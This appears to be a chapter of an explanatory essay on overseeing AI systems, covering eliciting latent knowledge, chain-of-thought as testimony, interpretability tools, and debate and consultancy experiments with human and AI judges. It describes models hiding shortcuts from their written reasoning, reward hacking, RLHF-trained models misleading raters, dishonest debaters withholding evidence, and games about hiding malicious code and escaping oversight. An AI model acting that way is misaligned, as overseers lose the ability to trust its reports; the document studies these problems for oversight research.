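Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Researchers have since made clearer progress on understanding why it is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, list several lines of work, including tests for tampering with measurements, methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and proposals for AI systems that are honest by design. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, has looked for a way to detect unusual predictions. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay.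 The idea is to learn how the model normally comes to predict a picture of the diamond, and raise an alarm when it reaches that prediction in a different way.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using the verdicts of an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict the engineer's verdict. It would behave the same way in training in either case, but what it had learned would affect its judgement of later code with errors too subtle for the engineer to see. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, a fully capable system will always learn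 to predict the engineer's verdicts.

The theorem shows that perfect feedback could produce either an honest or a dishonest system, but not how likely each is. It also assumes that training has no tendency to favour one over the other. It therefore does not rule out methods that favour simpler systems, which could help if honest systems turn out to be simpler, or methods that use evidence beyond a system's behaviour.

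### Written reasoning as testimony

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. This reasoning is the system's testimony about itself, so premise 2 applies. An overseer who trusts an answer because the reasoning looks careful is using one part of the system's output as evidence that another part is correct.

The reasoning can still be good evidence, as long as it could have revealed a problem. Systems sometimes write that they are about to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task. An overseer can usually believe such an admission, just as people believe an author who admits that a drug company paid for a study. Finding no admission is much weaker evidence that the system did nothing wrong, and how weak depends on how the system was trained.

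Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and discusses 90 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then penalises shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally applies to the written reasoning too. Afterwards the model might take 60 shortcuts on the same tasks and discuss only 36. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed one shortcut in ten before the penalty and four in ten after it. Someone who counted only the admissions would think shortcuts had fallen by 60%, when they had fallen by 40%.

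If trainers reward reasoning that looks good to them, the model may learn to write such reasoning whatever it is doing. A human simulator could arise in a similar way. An overseer can learn more from a model's admissions the less trainers reward or punish them.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it works, which gives the overseer a second source of evidence. In the vault example, those numbers might contain evidence of the tampering even if the reporter didn't mention it. Internal activity isn't written to persuade a reader, as a model's words can be, but a company could weaken this evidence too by training the model to pass tests of its internal activity.

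Nobody can read these numbers directly, so overseers need tools that translate them into words. Friedl and colleagues caution that an AI system may not have beliefs that people can interpret, in which case a tool might have nothing definite to translate.

An overseer who reads a translation of the model's activity also has to trust the tool that produced it. Researchers can test the tool on cases where they already know what the model has worked out, but those may be the easy cases. A tool that learned to give the descriptions researchers expected would pass such a test, as the human simulator does. The translation is most useful when it disagrees with the model's written reasoning. If the written reasoning describes an honest attempt at a task and the translated activity mentions the answer key, the overseer has a reason to investigate, even without knowing which account is right.

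Even a perfect reading of a system's internal activity would show only what the system believes. Friedl and colleagues distinguish *honesty*, reporting what one thinks most likely, from *truthfulness*, reporting what is true. In 2007, an honest system with access to every medical journal would have recommended celecoxib with pregabalin, and its internal activity would have shown that it believed the recommendation was sound.

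## Experiments with judges who cannot see the source

Researchers testing whether true arguments beat false ones need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot work out unaided. Most have used questions about a story the judge has not read. Two debaters read the whole story and argue for different answers. The judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote, and then picks an answer. In the consultancy version, one consultant who has read the story argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time.

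The stories usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers often choose its science fiction, because general knowledge is little help with an invented world. They also choose hard questions, which readers with unlimited time got right but most readers with only 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong.

### Quotations that software has checked

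In the main experiments of this kind since 2023, software has checked each quotation against the story and marked it as genuine if the words matched. Debaters can still quote selectively, but they can't pass off an invented passage as real.

The questions are also only about what happens in the story, so the story cannot be wrong about the answers. A medical paper makes claims about patients outside the text, so it can be genuine and still report invented data, as Scott Reuben's did. The experimenters have in effect made premise 3 of the regress argument false before the debate starts.

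A quotation is much stronger evidence when debaters cannot invent it. Suppose an honest debater can find a passage that seems to settle the question 60% of the time, and a dishonest one only 10% of the time. Such a passage is then six times as likely to come from the honest debater. If both could invent passages freely, both would always have one, and the judge could not use it to tell which debater was honest.

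### Early results with human judges

In one of the first experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one. These arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text choose the right answer. The same team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

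In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results with longer debates and practised debaters. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round lowered their score slightly. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the two formats did about equally well. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared.

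In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more effective. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Experiment | Judges | Correct without help | Correct with consultancy | Correct with debate |
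|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Combining up to six people's verdicts on the same question, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

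Judges in human consultancies were overconfident, which the accuracy figures do not show. Michael and colleagues scored each judge as log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by not listening to the consultant. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always claimed 74% confidence would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds, which averaged no more than 0.2. The rest of the loss must have come from misplaced confidence. Judges in human debates averaged −0.89.

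### Misleading by leaving evidence out

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. They could not forge quotations, so many of them left things out instead. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a decisive passage out of the consultant. That percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set. They read the transcript of every wrong judgement in their main test and found that this failure contributed to 74% of the mistakes in consultancies.

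A typical dishonest consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would disprove it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and got none. But an honest consultant may have none to give, so the judges, like the king who tested the jester, could not tell from the lack of it whether a consultant was honest.

In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. This also meant that debates needed to reveal less of the story. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average, while human consultants revealed 5.8%, and judges were still less accurate with consultants.

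When judges reached the wrong verdict, the honest debater had often missed or misused good evidence. Michael and colleagues found this in 46% of the mistakes they examined, and Khan and colleagues found it in 67%. In a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge hastily ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, which gave the honest debater no chance to reply.

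A second AI system could likewise tell the person with the two medicines about a study the assistant left out, but only if it had found that study. In the experiments, the opponent always has the missing evidence because both debaters are given the same complete story, but nobody can give two AI systems all the evidence about a drug.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level questions with pictures. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the sets with no hidden text, judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered without help. On the reading tasks, they did better with debate than when they answered without the text, but no better than when they could read it themselves.

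Debate may beat consultancy so consistently partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. The experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so it is less reliable than an adviser most people would choose to consult.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, removes this handicap. One AI model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, and it sees both the problem and the solution, so nobody controls its access to the evidence. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic, using a score that a judge cannot raise just by approving everything. Adding the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear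 difference for the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through the program with that input. This is a local check, since it doesn't matter whether the critic is trustworthy. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge treated the critic's view as one more opinion and did much less checking of its own after receiving it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an overseer should ask a critic for something to test instead of a verdict.

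Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. One independent critique may therefore be enough for tasks like these, and it takes less work than a full debate.

### Larger gaps in capability

Overseers will need these methods most when AI systems are far more capable than they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the gap affects the result. They had AI models of varying ability play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with this probability:

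1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponents. More capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed about the same regardless of capability, partly because a stronger debater also faces a stronger rival. In another game, one model hid malicious code in a program and another inspected the program, much as Thompson's auditor did. Greater capability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote hidden code that worked.

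Engels and colleagues then considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in a game about spotting a secret killer, 10.0% in one about finding hidden code, and 9.4% in one about stopping an AI from escaping. All four figures are lower for stronger systems. They come from simple games between models available in 2025, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often real oversight will fail.

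### Debates without checked quotations

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters can't use checked quotations. AI judges were less accurate when they saw only arguments, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. They were most accurate when they saw only quotations, which suggests that the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Some AI judges believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

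The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, comes closer to that situation with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants had no shared text or software to check quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In one debate, a copy argued that the United States had concluded in the 1970s that supersonic passenger flight was not viable. The other replied that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976 and that an American ban had kept it off profitable routes. The judge had to decide using only the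 arguments and prior knowledge.

Among 92 people who each read one debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 58%. With so few people, 58% is not clearly better than guessing. But only four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong one corrected it, so the debates did more than make people guess again. Consultancy did not improve accuracy among another 80 people, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

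This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that debate can withstand fabrication. The researchers did not count invented claims or compare these debates with ones that used checked quotations. Opus also had general knowledge of the subjects, so the honest debater usually had real facts to cite. An invented trial comparing two medicines would be harder to answer, because the honest debater might know nothing about it. None of the experiments described here tested human judges both with and without checked quotations, so we still don't know how much harm fabricated evidence does in a debate between AI systems.

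The October experiment also tested groups of judges. When the researchers combined three people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the people discuss the debate added nothing. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion, and copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. A panel of identical models therefore adds little, as a guru's followers add little to the guru's own opinion, because its members don't judge independently.

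### Trusting a system that is usually right

In practice, an overseer usually has one AI system's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this has the same structure as consultancy. The main difference is that a good system is right far more than half the time, which changes what a judge can contribute.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies rejected wrong answers 60% of the time. If right and wrong answers were equally common, their overall accuracy implies that they accepted right answers about 88% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, they would therefore, like the people who read ChatGPT's explanations, be less accurate than someone who accepted every answer, but they would stop 60% of the system's errors.

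People who know that a system is usually right probably won't remain so sceptical. In *Confirmation bias*, researchers told participants that the AI model they were questioning was usually but not always correct. In the first of two studies, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

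In the second study, participants read long answers from the same model and could then research them online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Aslett and colleagues found something similar when people searched for evidence about false news.

The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

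AI judges can be even more deferential. Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real system would, and the judge was as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. In debates where one side chose its answer, judges were slightly less likely to accept a right choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one, and an overseer who adds a debate should expect the same tradeoff.

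How this trade works out in practice is uncertain, because Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. The experiments show that an informed opponent can help a judge who lacks the evidence, but they involve short questions with known answers. An overseer may have to check a 40-citation report whose errors nobody has listed.

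### Whether the truth has an advantage

Debate depends on honest debaters gaining more from skill than dishonest ones do. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters in their reading task became more persuasive, they improved more when defending the right answer than the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. For consultants, who argued without an opponent, skill helped more with defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate.

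Training a model on human approval can have the same effect as hiring a more persuasive consultant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. They then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on QuALITY questions and 18 on programming tasks. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, but as in the vault example, the raters could reward only what looked right to them.

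Training through debate might avoid this, but the results so far are mixed. The October 2026 paper on human judges cites one recent experiment in which debate training made models less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

AI systems are now probably more persuasive than the human debaters in the early experiments were. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The results concern persuasion in general and do not show whether AI is more persuasive when it tells the truth. But they make it risky to assume that an overseer will notice when a capable system is arguing for something false.

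### Judging proposals before anyone has tried them

Overseers must also decide which research to approve, when there may be nothing to quote or look up because nobody has done the work yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. AI models had to choose the proposal in each pair that experts had labelled as better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Coin tosses would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

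These models can solve very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. No such check exists for choosing between two untested proposals, and the labels are only expert opinion. A model that disagreed with the experts could be a worse judge than they are, or occasionally a better one. To find out which, researchers would have to carry out both proposals and compare the results, which could take months for a single pair.
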